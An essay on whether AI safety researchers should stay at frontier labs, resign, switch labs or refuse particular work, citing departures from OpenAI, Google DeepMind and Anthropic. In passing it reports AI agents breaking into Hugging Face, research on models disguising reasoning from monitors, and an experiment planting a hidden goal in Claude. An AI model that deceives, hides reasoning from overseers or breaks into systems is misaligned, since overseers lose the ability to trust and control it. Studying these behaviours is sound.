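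Ellen listed the commercial benefit of safety research among his four reasons for thinking that such research at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind does net harm. He also worried that a researcher who studies a dangerous capability may inspire colleagues to build it. The commercial argument assumes that the benefit to the company matters more than the added safety. A defender can reply that a more useful model is not necessarily more dangerous. Leaving also doesn't avoid the problem, since labs can use research that outsiders publish.

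A more radical reason to leave is what Ellen called interactive complexity. While safety researchers look for a general method of containing AI, other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. He thought the researchers could not catch up. A defender of staying would reply that a measure that catches some escapes is worth having even if it cannot catch them all. The case for Shlegeris's ten employees depends on this. If Ellen is right, safety research is also nearly as futile at a charity as at a lab, so a researcher who believes him should probably work on restricting AI instead.

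Competition was another of Ellen's reasons. DeepMind merged with Google's other main AI team, OpenAI went into partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic pitched investors on a model ten times more capable. As priorities shift, managers can assign a safety researcher work she never agreed to do and fire her if she refuses. Ellen also thought that long hours among similarly paid colleagues would impair the researcher's judgement. Ellen's evidence that companies were already reassigning safety staff was a third-hand report about DeepMind, which he could not confirm. Someone who defends staying can accept that the pressure exists but deny that the researcher must leave now, since she could wait for an order she is unwilling to follow. That reply is weaker if her judgement is likely to change before the order comes.

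Ellen's remaining reason was safety-washing. A lab that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. A researcher therefore has a reason to leave if she lends the company more credibility than her work deserves. The commenter who defended capabilities jobs replied that the company would fill the post anyway, with someone who cared less about the danger, and that the safety-washing would continue slightly less effectively.

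The critics' claim about most safety work rests on judgement rather than a count of projects, and even if it is right about most, it may be wrong about a particular one. A researcher whose work mainly makes the product more obedient has more reason to worry than one who reviews records of what the company's own models have done. Either researcher can also ask whether her managers would act on an unwelcome finding.

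### What a company's conduct reveals

William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI on teams preparing to control AI smarter than its supervisors. After resigning, he wrote *Principles for the AGI Race*, which proposed a standard by which employees could judge a lab trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as AI able to do most things a person can do. While at OpenAI, he had sometimes imagined being a nuclear physicist in the 1940s and perhaps joining the Manhattan Project. He hoped he would have resigned, as Joseph Rotblat did, once it was clear that Hitler would not get the bomb. He distrusted simply choosing whatever seems likely to have the best consequences, because someone inside such a project may be misinformed, or influenced by colleagues without noticing. He therefore wanted rules that would limit the damage if he was wrong.

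Two of Saunders's eight principles concern decisions that might cause a disaster. The company should seek the broadest legitimate authority, and at least involve people who have no money or power at stake. It should not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming, independently reviewed evidence of a net benefit. Saunders thought benefits of 1.1 times the costs would not be enough, though ten times might be, and that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of doom was probably too high. He ranked the kinds of evidence a company might offer, from mathematical proof, which he considered impossible for AI, down to "vibes". He thought patching a harmful behaviour without understanding its cause was unacceptably dangerous, because similar faults might remain.

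Saunders thought the first nuclear test could meet a standard of overwhelming evidence, because physicists had calculated that it would not set fire to the atmosphere. A commenter pointed out that Enrico Fermi and others were still rechecking the calculations on the day of the test. If physicists with a good theory were unsure, an AI company will find it very hard to provide such evidence.

Saunders proposed four more principles for a company in a race, by which he meant one that does something otherwise harmful because it thinks its own victory would be better for the world. Such a company should write down when it would stop, find out how close its rivals are, weigh how much worse it would be if they won, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. He also warned against giving power to people whom nobody can hold to account.

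Under the last principle, employees should notice when they can no longer uphold the others. Managers may withhold important information or shut them out of decisions. Bad decisions may go uncorrected, plausible alternatives may not be seriously considered, and there may be no way to hold leaders accountable. Saunders admitted it is difficult to know what to do then, but thought the safest default was "to just leave".

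OpenAI met part of this standard. The first draft of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for assessing dangerous models, did not say whether the company would release a model rated Critical, the highest level of risk. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI promised not to release High or Critical models unless it could reduce the risk. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers, and Saunders saw almost no serious attempt to find an alternative to racing. He lost trust in the company's leaders after the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He also criticised Anthropic, which had persuaded California legislators to drop a proposed oversight body from an AI safety bill, SB 1047. Fortune (2026) reported that few departing researchers had publicly rebuked Anthropic before Coxon did.

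Saunders assumes that the way a company treats warnings now predicts how it will behave when much more is at stake. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that leaving is the safest response. He said he feared the consequences of acting more than those of not acting, which is a good reason not to release a dangerous model. But resigning is also an action, and when a safety researcher resigns, the company may lose a safeguard. Saunders reported that many or all of the people who had argued against releasing Critical models later left OpenAI, so they will not be there to object if the company reopens the question.

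Saunders treated bad conduct mainly as a sign of bad decisions to come, while Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, left because Google had already done something he could not be part of. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose. The contract stated that the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but Turner, in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), called this wording non-binding, and Google had no right to veto lawful uses. Google DeepMind and several of its leaders had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought those leaders should explain how staying was consistent with the pledge, renounce it or quit. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that several employees had publicly said they resigned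 over the deal.

Turner's objection applies whatever an employee's job is, even if her departure would change nothing. It does assume that working for a company supports what the company does, and Carlsmith would deny that this settles the matter. Turner also argued that trying to influence a company from inside had proved worthless, because the employees with ethical concerns had not won a single binding restriction. But Turner acknowledged that Google had withdrawn from a Pentagon drone competition after an internal ethics review, so a defender of staying could answer that some objections do succeed.

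Turner's campaign can also support the case for staying. He collected about 250 signatures on an internal petition and helped persuade Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that Google employees' signatures on the brief had made some officials more wary of relying on the company. He could hardly have done this from outside. He left after the deal was signed and he had run out of ways to oppose it.

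### What people can do outside

Bilal Chughtai announced in September 2026 that he had left Google DeepMind, where he worked on AGI safety and alignment. The research posts listed under his forum name, bilalchughtai, include work on why it is hard to test a deception detector for AI, and on models that learn to disguise their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring. A job like this might be worth keeping for its safety value, if any lab job is.

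His public statement was mainly about the technology. "I earnestly believe that AI has the potential to kill us all," he wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post*, adding that time to prevent it might be running out. He cited the Hugging Face break-in and said that AI was becoming more capable much faster than researchers were learning to align it. According to Asianet Newsable, he said that people have only an extremely rudimentary understanding of how to train systems that "deeply want what we want." He was still optimistic that people could avoid disaster if the companies coordinated to end what he called a manic race.

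Carlsmith shares much of this fear and concluded that he should join a lab, so the danger alone is not enough reason for a safety researcher to leave one. She also has to believe she can do more about it elsewhere. According to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026), Chughtai said his next job would be to help more people work on reducing the risk of catastrophe. His colleague Josh Engels had left a few weeks earlier for METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Engels had enjoyed his work at DeepMind but was worried about recursive self-improvement, and he turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

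METR can publish findings about several companies, and its employees do not need those companies to succeed. Saunders thought too few people had such independence. He planned to help build expertise in government or civil society because, if all the talented researchers went to the labs, nobody else would understand the technology well enough to take part in decisions about it. Critics of lab work add that anyone who can get a research job at a frontier lab can probably do good research elsewhere.

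*Reflections on AISI*, by a researcher leaving the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes such work favourably and credits the institute with doing much to sharpen discussion of AI risk within the UK and partner governments. The researcher planned to start a non-profit alignment group. But the researcher was describing an employer he or she liked, and Engels and Chughtai had barely begun their new work when they wrote about it, so none of these accounts shows how much people achieve after leaving.

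Leaving can also make it easier to speak out. Turner avoided journalists during his campaign inside Google, even off the record. Afterwards he published a long account naming the executives and academics he thought had failed to act, along with a version of his 25-page proposal on military AI that any company could adopt. He still did not quote private conversations without permission, and he warned readers that they could not verify his brief descriptions of them.

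But resigning does not automatically give employees this freedom. Saunders had intended to leave quietly to avoid causing trouble for colleagues who wanted to stay. Then OpenAI gave him an agreement under which departing employees could lose shares they had already earned, worth millions of dollars, if they criticised the company. He said this destroyed what trust he had left. OpenAI began to withdraw the terms only after they became public and drew pressure from inside and outside the company.

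The claim that outside work is more valuable is weakest for people whose work depends on a lab's own systems. Carlsmith could not have helped write Claude's constitution from a university. Outside investigators also need cooperation from insiders, as METR did from Korbak at OpenAI. Engels will therefore be more effective at METR if some worried employees stay in the labs.

### The company carries on

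The obvious objection to leaving is that the lab will continue without the person who left. OpenAI continued after the safety departures of 2024, and two years later its agents were capable enough to break into Hugging Face. Turner thought Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, and he did not claim that his departure had changed the Pentagon deal.

Ellen thought it was a mistake to consider each resignation separately. He argued that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending lab jobs and openly called the work harmful, a whole community might begin to restrict it. This is possible, but it depends on many other people, and a single employee cannot count on them to act.

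The objection is strongest against the hope that resigning will slow AI down. It has little force against Turner's view that he could not in good conscience work for Google after the deal. Nor does it refute the case for leaving to do more useful work, since the new job can be worth doing even if the old employer is unaffected.

O'Callahan accepted that taking his foot off the accelerator would make very little difference when millions of people were pressing it, but he pointed out that very little is more than nothing. That was a reasonable answer for him, because he didn't think his team's goal was good for people and he had debugging projects of his own to return to. A safety researcher making the same calculation also has to subtract whatever protection her work was providing.

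## Moving to a lab thought to be safer

A safety researcher who moves to a lab she thinks is more careful can continue her protective work and still have access to unreleased models. She brings her skills to the new lab, and her old employer loses them. If many people do the same, a company that neglects safety will struggle to keep its staff.

Some research depends on that access. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described a project at Anthropic in which Evan Hubinger wanted to give a version of Claude the hidden aim of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, then see whether standard training would remove the deception.

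The point about keeping staff is Hirschman's theory of exit applied to employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called his version of it a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which gives those companies the explanation that exit normally lacks. He says that after a few candidates do this, the companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, though he is describing the success of his own strategy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted the passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but worried that candidates might name a safety practice merely to fit in at Anthropic, and so mislead the other company about why it was losing people.

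This pressure requires real differences between companies. Researchers who move among equally reckless labs are like Hirschman's customers who switch between firms with the same defect.

### Why people have moved

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, often in senior posts, before they left in 2020 and 2021 to start the company. By their account, they moved mainly for safety reasons. They told Vox that they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the beginning. They were also handing control of its board to a group of experts who would gain only limited financial benefit from its success. OpenAI declined to comment.

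Hirschman's dissatisfied customers usually switch to an existing company, but Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own because they believed that leading on safety required building advanced models. OpenAI lost some of its internal critics and gained a competitor. The departures do not seem to have led to much lasting improvement at OpenAI. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reported in 2024 that the company had disbanded its Superalignment team. Nobody knows whether the founders would have achieved more by staying.

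Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, thinks the founding of Anthropic did harm. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him arguing that if people this worried are building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, who was debating him, thought Anthropic was well placed to deal with the safety problem, though he would have preferred that nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

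Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 after disagreeing with its leaders about priorities, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*. Later that month he joined Anthropic, saying he would continue the superalignment mission there. He explained in much more detail why he had left OpenAI than why he had chosen Anthropic. The move was clearly about safety, but he wanted a company that would support his research, and he did not object to building powerful models as such.

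Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can make AI models misbehave, had a narrower complaint. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he explained that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years because its leaders had made it increasingly difficult to publish security research. He thought researchers should share findings about flaws in AI by default, and write them up without promotional gloss or legal hedging. He had published his papers only by forcing them through, regardless of the rules. He praised his colleagues and immediate managers, and kept the details of his complaints private.

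Carlini considered starting a security non-profit, for which he had several potential funders, and briefly considered a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of large models before the company released them. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising other people on theirs. The choice was also easier to reverse. If everything at Anthropic turned out terrible, he could leave after two months and "no one but me is worse off for it". He would have felt obliged to give a non-profit or a university at least two or three years, to avoid wasting donors' money or other people's time.

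Being able to quit is a good reason to join for someone who is unsure about a company and expects to learn quickly once there. But Carlini was going to do safety and security research, whereas a capabilities researcher who quits after two months cannot take back the improvements she has made, and other people may be worse off if those improvements are dangerous. She also has to notice that something is wrong while surrounded by colleagues who think it is fine. Carlini planned to stay for a year and then reconsider. He did not expect full artificial general intelligence within two or three years, but said he should probably rethink everything if it began to look possible.

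He had also checked Anthropic unusually carefully, spending more than twenty hours talking to its people, from founders to junior researchers. They consistently told him that they wanted to make the whole field safer. He still advised against ever trusting a company completely, and admitted that he had received assurances that other recruits might not get. His enquiries gave him good reason to think that Anthropic would let him publish, but he learned less about whether it would stop building a model it couldn't control.

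People who worry about AI have moved between labs in different directions. Neel Nanda, who signed a 2024 letter about the industry's serious risks, had worked at Anthropic before Google DeepMind, according to NBC Washington's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's ‘serious risks'*. Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because he considered Anthropic more cautious, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’*. He left the industry the same year.

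### Whether Anthropic is safer

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, did research on training AI to use computers, and rose to lead a team that built tools for the company's researchers. He quit around the end of August 2026. That November, he wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) that he had left partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed".

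He had joined because he believed the people developing AGI should understand its risks and be willing to make sacrifices to avoid them. He still thinks Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. But he came to see a danger in the belief that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good. If employees believe this, they have an altruistic reason to keep the company ahead, and any safety measure that might make it fall behind becomes harder to justify.

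Zarkesh thought this helped to explain how Anthropic's strategy had changed. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research. Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also cited its withdrawal of a pledge to pause under certain conditions, and its reversal of a decision to stop offering zero data retention, under which a company keeps no record of what customers do with its models.

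In his view, the belief also distorts how people at Anthropic see its rivals. The company justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it cannot trust others to lead. That justification weakens if employees judge OpenAI more generously, so they have a reason to keep thinking badly of it. An employee has a similar reason to misjudge herself, because an accurate view may require her to consider that work she is proud of has done harm. Zarkesh said he did not appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left, after almost two years at the company, which suggests that Carlini's two months may be optimistic.

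His main example was OpenAI's decision in November to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *研究者离职后公开信爆火* (2026), from the Chinese site 新浪科技, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that the labs use perplexity, along with other tests, to set limits that no model could pass until its developer had shown adequate safeguards. Labs usually guard these figures closely, and Zarkesh called the release a "true olive branch". Amodei gave the release one sentence in an essay of about 4,000 words, which Zarkesh considered dismissive.

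The example supports his argument only partly. Zarkesh conceded that OpenAI might favour a perplexity limit because it would help OpenAI compete, and that perplexity is a very rough guide to how much harm a model can cause. 新浪科技 also reported his complaint that OpenAI's leaders, in an essay published the same day as Amodei's, had not responded to Anthropic's proposals for slowing down. Commercial rivalry could explain both omissions, without any special moral belief at Anthropic.

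Zarkesh also gave Anthropic a great deal of credit for its alignment research, its work on regulation, its efforts to make people aware of the risks, and several recent sacrifices. These sacrifices included letting outside evaluators work within the company and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. Anthropic also delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that the company would experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new model to do research on its successor. These steps show that Anthropic has sometimes accepted a competitive disadvantage for the sake of safety.

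Amodei had defended his strategy in October, before Zarkesh's letter appeared. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, had listed actions by Anthropic that seemed to conflict with its warnings, including computing deals worth $500 billion and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei accepted that some of these were mistakes, but said they were far outweighed by safety decisions that had set the company back. For example, Anthropic had held back its Mythos models from general release between February and June while it strengthened protections against their use for hacking. He thought this had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead. Mowshowitz agreed that the decisions had set Anthropic back, though he thought other considerations had forced it to make several of them.

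This record is a reason to prefer Anthropic to a company that would have released the models at once, but it does not show how large the difference between labs is now. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and Zarkesh found after leaving that other companies had come to share many of Anthropic's concerns. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quoted him saying he had been "far too cynical" about Sam Altman. He had spent three months talking to people outside Anthropic, including employees of its rivals, and they may have influenced him as his old colleagues once did. Someone choosing between labs can still follow the advice he gave his former colleagues, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员*, to talk to people elsewhere in the industry.

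### What a transfer does to the race

Even if one lab is safer, a capabilities researcher who joins it makes one competitor stronger while she makes another weaker. Suppose that her departure costs lab A *x* months of progress and her arrival gives lab B *y* months. Let *a* and *b* be the risk that each month of progress adds at A and at B. Other labs may hurry to keep up with B, so let *q* be the extra progress they make for every month B gains, after subtracting any pressure that A's loss takes off them. If their progress is as dangerous as A's, her move changes the total risk by

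*yb* + *qya* − *xa*

The move helps only if this is negative. Suppose that *x* and *y* are both one month, that a month's progress at B is 60% as dangerous as at A, and that *q* is 0.2. The total risk then falls by 0.2*a*. If the other labs respond more strongly, so that *q* is 0.5, the total risk rises by 0.1*a*, even though she moved to the more careful company.

If she had left the industry instead, the risk would have fallen by *a*, five times as much as in the first example. On these assumptions, a capabilities researcher can do more good by moving than by leaving only if progress at B makes the world safer by enough to outweigh how much it speeds up other companies. Amodei claims roughly this. He told Calvin that a company at the frontier is far more effective at getting others to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replied to the later essay that a company could also set an example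 from second place or joint first, and that Anthropic's standards were still woefully inadequate. He also thought Anthropic's racing led others to race.

Zarkesh believes that *q* is large. He argued that Anthropic had pushed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and had sped up Chinese AI through distillation (training one model on the answers of a stronger one). Amodei said Anthropic was cracking down on distillation and refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. Neither measured the effect on rivals, but there is better evidence about Anthropic's own pace. 新浪科技 reported that METR found in an 11-week assessment that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, largely because AI was helping to develop them. A capabilities researcher who moves there for safety reasons is therefore joining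 a company that is speeding up. The Week's *Anthropic* quoted the journalist Jasmine Sun as writing that Anthropic would use the money from its share sale to buy computing power "to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals do".

A safety researcher has to compare the protection A loses with the protection B gains. Shlegeris's argument about the ten employees suggests that the researcher may be more useful at A, where few others would do the work, but only if A lets her do it. Leike said his team lacked the computing power it needed, and Carlini said DeepMind was stopping him from working effectively, so their employers lost less when they left than their skills would suggest. Carlini also expected Anthropic to publish its safety research, because he thought nobody should treat safety as a competitive advantage. If it does, DeepMind can still use his findings.

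## Staying while refusing some of the work

An employee can keep her job but refuse to work on particular projects. If she moved to another lab, she would still be using her skills in the industry she worries about. In Hirschman's terms, refusing some of the work is partly voice and partly exit, because she stays and argues while her managers lose some of her labour, as they would lose all of it if she left.

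In September 2026, around the time Jacob Coxon resigned, people who worry about AI were arguing online over a proposal that lab employees should stop resigning. Instead, they should tell their managers openly that they will not do work they consider harmful, carry on with the rest, and let the company decide whether to fire them. In a stronger version, an employee who thinks her own work is harmless but the company as a whole is doing wrong would stop working entirely until the company halted its training runs. This version is harder to defend, since a manager can fire her for doing no work without seeming to punish her for her moral objections.

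In both versions, the employee's managers know what work she is refusing and why. Some critics of OpenAI have instead urged its employees to do deliberately poor work while appearing to cooperate. Others reject this as dishonest, because colleagues rely on an employee's good faith and she is free to quit. Defenders of the tactic answer that OpenAI broke faith first by abandoning its charitable purpose.

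### Why a company might hesitate to fire her

An employee who refuses some of the work, unlike one who resigns, makes her managers decide whether to keep her. Supporters of the proposal think that firing her for declining to make AI more powerful would attract more press coverage than her resignation and do more damage inside the company. The labs' leaders present themselves as thoughtful people doing their best with a dangerous technology, and many talented researchers work for them partly for that reason. If the leaders fired a respected colleague for acting on concern about that danger, without trying to negotiate first, her teammates would trust them less, and investors might too.

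Supporters therefore expect managers to talk to the employee who refuses before firing her, and to look for a change she could accept. If they find one, the company has improved a little and her colleagues have learned that they can refuse work too. If the managers fire her anyway, her colleagues may be frightened for a while, but supporters think the loss of trust would outlast the fear.

Waging Nonviolence's *Why loyalty shifts are key to defeating autocrats* (2026) describes a parallel in politics, where a few people who defy a government can embolden others who had privately agreed with them. After the law firm Perkins Coie sued rather than bend to pressure from the Trump administration, Jenner & Block and WilmerHale sued too. But these firms could ask a court to protect them, and their defiance was public from the start, whereas a refusal at a lab may be known only to the employee's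 own team.

The argument about reputation is strongest when the company cares about looking conscientious and colleagues already respect the employee. It would be weak at the careless company Buck Shlegeris imagined, where ten worried employees keep their jobs by causing little trouble.

Supporters also argue that an employee who stays and refuses some of the work keeps her post from going to someone with no qualms about it. Waging Nonviolence raises the same worry about officials who resign under an authoritarian government, and lists refusing particular directives while staying in the job as another way to withdraw support. In a lab this protection is limited, because managers can give the refused task to a colleague the same afternoon, and a well-funded company can hire another engineer without waiting for a vacancy. Keeping a post matters more when it carries authority, for example if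 a release requires the employee's approval.

Supporters say that refusing some of the work is more convincing than resigning because the employee sacrifices more. She risks dismissal every day, and investors and future employers may avoid someone who might stop work on principle. Critics doubt that the public will see it that way while she still draws a very large salary. She only puts her pay and unvested shares at risk, whereas someone who resigns gives them up at once. Her sacrifice becomes comparable if the company fires her.

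### Sidelining and pretexts

The most common reply was that the company probably wouldn't fire her, but could move her to a comfortable job with no influence and wait for a mistake that gave it a respectable reason to dismiss her. If she had resigned, she could have chosen when to leave and explained why herself. One critic thought a company would rather keep a less useful employee than create a martyr, and would have little to complain about if she was doing safety work in the meantime.

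How much being sidelined matters depends on what she wanted. If she wanted to avoid contributing to something harmful, a dull job on the edge of the company achieves that. But if she hoped to change the company's plans or warn the public, being sidelined defeats her purpose without creating any event that a journalist could report.

The worry that a company would fire her on a pretext is realistic. Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI was not over refused work, but someone who had refused work could end up in a similar dispute, with outsiders unable to tell why the company had fired her. She can protect herself to some extent by asking for the instruction in writing, keeping a record of her objection, and refusing openly when she would have to act. She would also be wise to consult her own lawyer beforehand. Even a sympathiser with the proposal warned that she should prepare for some stressful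 months in which managers pressure her, colleagues gossip and her achievements count for less.

Neither side has much evidence about what companies do when an employee stays but refuses some of the work. One sceptic initially expected a lab to fire such a person within a month or two. He became less sure of this during the argument, but remained unconvinced that refusing works better than resigning publicly, and wanted to see the two compared in other harmful industries, such as tobacco or leaded petrol. One supporter said that among people who refused Covid vaccines, those who made their employers dismiss them had resisted more effectively than those who quit, but this was an impression and not based on a comparison of outcomes.

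Supporters can cite Hirschman's point that employees who voice objections can still leave later, so they lose little by trying refusal first. A worried employee could decline one project, see how her managers react, and resign if they ignore her. She would learn something about the company that she wouldn't learn by resigning straight away. The risk is that her managers use the time to prepare their own account of her departure.

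### What outsiders can see

A refusal to do some of the work is much harder for outsiders to verify than a resignation. Confidentiality may prevent the employee from naming the project, so an outsider cannot tell whether she turned down crucial research or a tedious project she never wanted. She may also deceive herself. If she plans to refuse harmful work, argue with colleagues and give away part of her salary, she can compromise on any of these without anyone else noticing. Some people want a shared standard of conduct for lab employees, but such a standard is hard to maintain if nobody can see who is meeting it.

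Some critics also object that every respected employee who stays makes the company look more respectable, even if she personally does nothing wrong. Remmelt Ellen made a similar complaint about safety researchers. Refusing work openly partly answers this objection inside the company, where colleagues know what she objects to, but the public sees only that a well-known researcher still works there.

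She could announce her refusal publicly. This would remove much of the cover and make it more awkward for the company to sideline her quietly. But it would also give her managers grounds to accuse her of disclosing internal business, a pretext they could use against her.

### Choosing what to refuse

The proposal is for employees to refuse "bad things", but it does not define them, and few tasks at a lab are plainly wrong. An engineer may easily recognise a weapons project, but it is harder to judge a repair to software that both safety and capabilities researchers use, or a technique that makes a model more obedient and therefore easier to sell. An employee in a safety job is especially unlikely to receive an order so objectionable that the public would readily understand a refusal.

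Some critics think almost every task at OpenAI or Anthropic is harmful, including much of the safety research. An employee who agrees with them has almost nothing left to do once she has refused the harmful work. Robert O'Callahan was close to this position at Google. Refusing some of the work is a real alternative to leaving only for someone who thinks the company has other work worth doing.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, has said that he was committed from his first day there to not working on anything harmful, and that he counted capabilities work as harmful. His pledge also covered less obvious cases. He would not work directly on improving reinforcement learning from human feedback, on making assistants "helpful, honest and harmless" (a common description of what such training aims at), or on the model spec. He said he had passed up many opportunities to do this work.

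The closest Gao came was research on what goes wrong when a lab trains a model too hard on an imperfect measure of what people want. The model's score on that measure keeps rising after its answers have stopped improving by the standard people care about. He studied how this happens in general and deliberately avoided improving the training method itself.

His rule would exclude some of what many people call safety work, including Joe Carlsmith's work on Claude's constitution. Both men worry about catastrophe and took jobs at frontier labs, so people who share that worry can still disagree about which tasks to refuse.

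Gao called his experience useful evidence but probably unusual. OpenAI's culture was different when he joined, his first manager was extremely relaxed, and he already had a reputation in machine learning. He also described declining opportunities, which is easier than refusing orders. His case shows that a lab has employed someone on these terms, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen to an unknown engineer who suddenly announced, after two years of building models, that she would stop.

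A critic of Gao's approach argued that nobody can do useful alignment work while avoiding all contributions to capabilities. In his view, researchers need to know how advanced systems behave and how labs train them, and those who refuse all capabilities work will have no influence on how safe the systems are. His main example was human feedback. His opponent agreed that alignment and capabilities work are hard to separate but concluded that both should slow down so that society has time to prepare. Gao's own research is some evidence against their shared premise, because a study of how training fails need not make the product better, although a lab could use his results to improve its training.

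Gao set his limits before he started, so he avoids an objection to the usual form of the proposal. If a person should not take a harmful job, it is odd to advise her to keep it once she realises what it is. Supporters can say that by then she has earned her colleagues' respect, so they will take her refusal more seriously. But she earned that respect partly by doing the work she now objects to. As general advice, this would tell worried people to join a lab, help it for a year or two, and then refuse, and hardly anyone would keep to such a plan.

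### Evidence from democracies under threat

Some supporters of refusal look to research on governments that erode democracy from within. *When Loyalties Shift*, a Just Security article by two staff members of the Horizons Project, an American pro-democracy organisation, distinguishes between "breaking" from an institution and "binding" within it. Breaking includes resigning in protest, while binding includes persuading colleagues privately. An employee who stays but refuses a task is also acting from within.

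Jonathan Pinckney and Claire Trilling tested how well such actions work in *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding* (2025). For a random sample of periods in which democracy was declining, they collected data on the actions of resistance campaigns and of four "pillars of support". Pillars are groups a government depends on, such as security forces, civil servants and businesses. The resistance campaigns were associated with the protection of democracy, though they succeeded less often than campaigns against outright autocracies.

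A campaign organiser who applied the research to AI labs reports that when a campaign relied mainly on quiet outreach to a pillar, the pillar moved towards democracy about 39% of the time. Campaigns that relied on pressure did worse than no campaign at all. The organiser also reports that, among the actions pillars themselves took, noncooperation succeeded 67% of the time, about twice as often as verbal protest (33%).

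The sample is small, however. Protests made up 57% of the 293 recorded actions, so at most 126 were noncooperation, and several of those may come from the same crisis. The figures also show only that noncooperation and success tended to occur together. Caren and Johnston (2025) wrote in *Mobilization Summer Update*, the newsletter of the journal that published the paper, that campaigns can protect democracy "only if" they shift loyalties through quiet outreach, but an association cannot support a claim that strong. Waging Nonviolence points out that many people abandon a government because it already looks weak or the economy is failing. If so, officials may refuse orders most readily when the government is about to lose anyway, and their refusals would look more effective than they were.

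Comparing companies with governments raises further doubts. The more serious one is that an official can often point to a constitution or a law to show which orders she should refuse, while a lab employee usually has only her own judgement that a training run is reckless, and her colleagues may not share it. The objection that the comparison is misleading because dissenters under a repressive government fear violence, and well-paid engineers don't, is weaker than it seems. The governments in question were elected, and most of the people who turned against them apparently risked their careers and friendships rather than prison.

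The quiet outreach in Pinckney and Trilling's data also came from activists approaching the pillars. Its closest counterpart would be a campaigner who patiently befriends people at a lab. An employee talking to her own teammates is a looser match, though she may well be more persuasive than a stranger.

Speaking out and resigning sometimes influence companies too. Just Security recounts that after Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, called for the National Guard to be sent to San Francisco, current and former employees criticised him and the investor Ron Conway resigned from the board of the company's charitable arm. Benioff apologised and withdrew the remark. Salesforce gave up very little when he did so, whereas a lab that cancels a training run may fall behind its competitors.

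The largest difference is scale. A pillar of support is a whole group or institution, such as an army or civil service, and a government that loses its cooperation cannot quickly replace it. A single employee who declines a project withholds much less, unless her skills are very scarce or enough colleagues refuse with her.

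## What research on employees shows about speaking up and quitting

Studies of employees are closer to a lab employee's situation than studies of political crises are. Psychologists and economists have tested Hirschman's theory on communications workers, truck drivers, restaurant staff and others. They have learned a lot about who quits but much less about who speaks up, and they have hardly studied whether employers change anything in response.

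### Four responses to a worsening job

Some employees neither quit nor complain and simply stop trying. Dan Farrell, a management researcher, included this response, called neglect, in a 1983 study of how people react to an unsatisfying job. Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues (1988), in *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, then proposed a theory of what leads employees to each response, drawing partly on Caryl Rusbult's earlier work on close relationships. They defined the four responses broadly:

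- Exit means quitting, transferring, looking for another job, or thinking about quitting.
- Voice means trying to improve matters, for example by talking to a supervisor, suggesting a solution, going to a union or blowing the whistle.
- Loyalty means waiting and hoping that things will improve, while supporting the organisation.
- Neglect means letting things get worse through lost interest, lateness, absence or careless work.

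Loyalty in this model is a behavior, whereas Hirschman meant an attachment that might lead an employee to speak up. The model also classes voice and loyalty as constructive, and exit and neglect as destructive, based only on how they affect the relationship between employee and employer. A researcher's resignation from a reckless lab would therefore count as destructive even if it prevented a disaster.

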